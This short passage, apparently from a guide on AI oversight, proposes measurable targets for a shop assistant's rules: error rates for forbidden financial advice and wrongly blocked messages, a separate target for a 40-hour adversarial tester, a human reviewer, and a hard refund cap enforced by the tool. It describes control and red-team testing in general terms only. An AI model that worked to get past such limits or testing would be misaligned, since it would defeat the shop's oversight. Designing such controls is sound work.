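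For example, the shop could replace "the assistant must never give financial advice" with a limit of one such response per 1,000 ordinary conversations. It could also limit wrongly blocked messages to one in 200, set a separate target for a tester who spends 40 hours trying to break the rule, and name an employee to review the errors. The $500 limit on refund payments needs no error rate, because the refund tool can refuse any larger amount.
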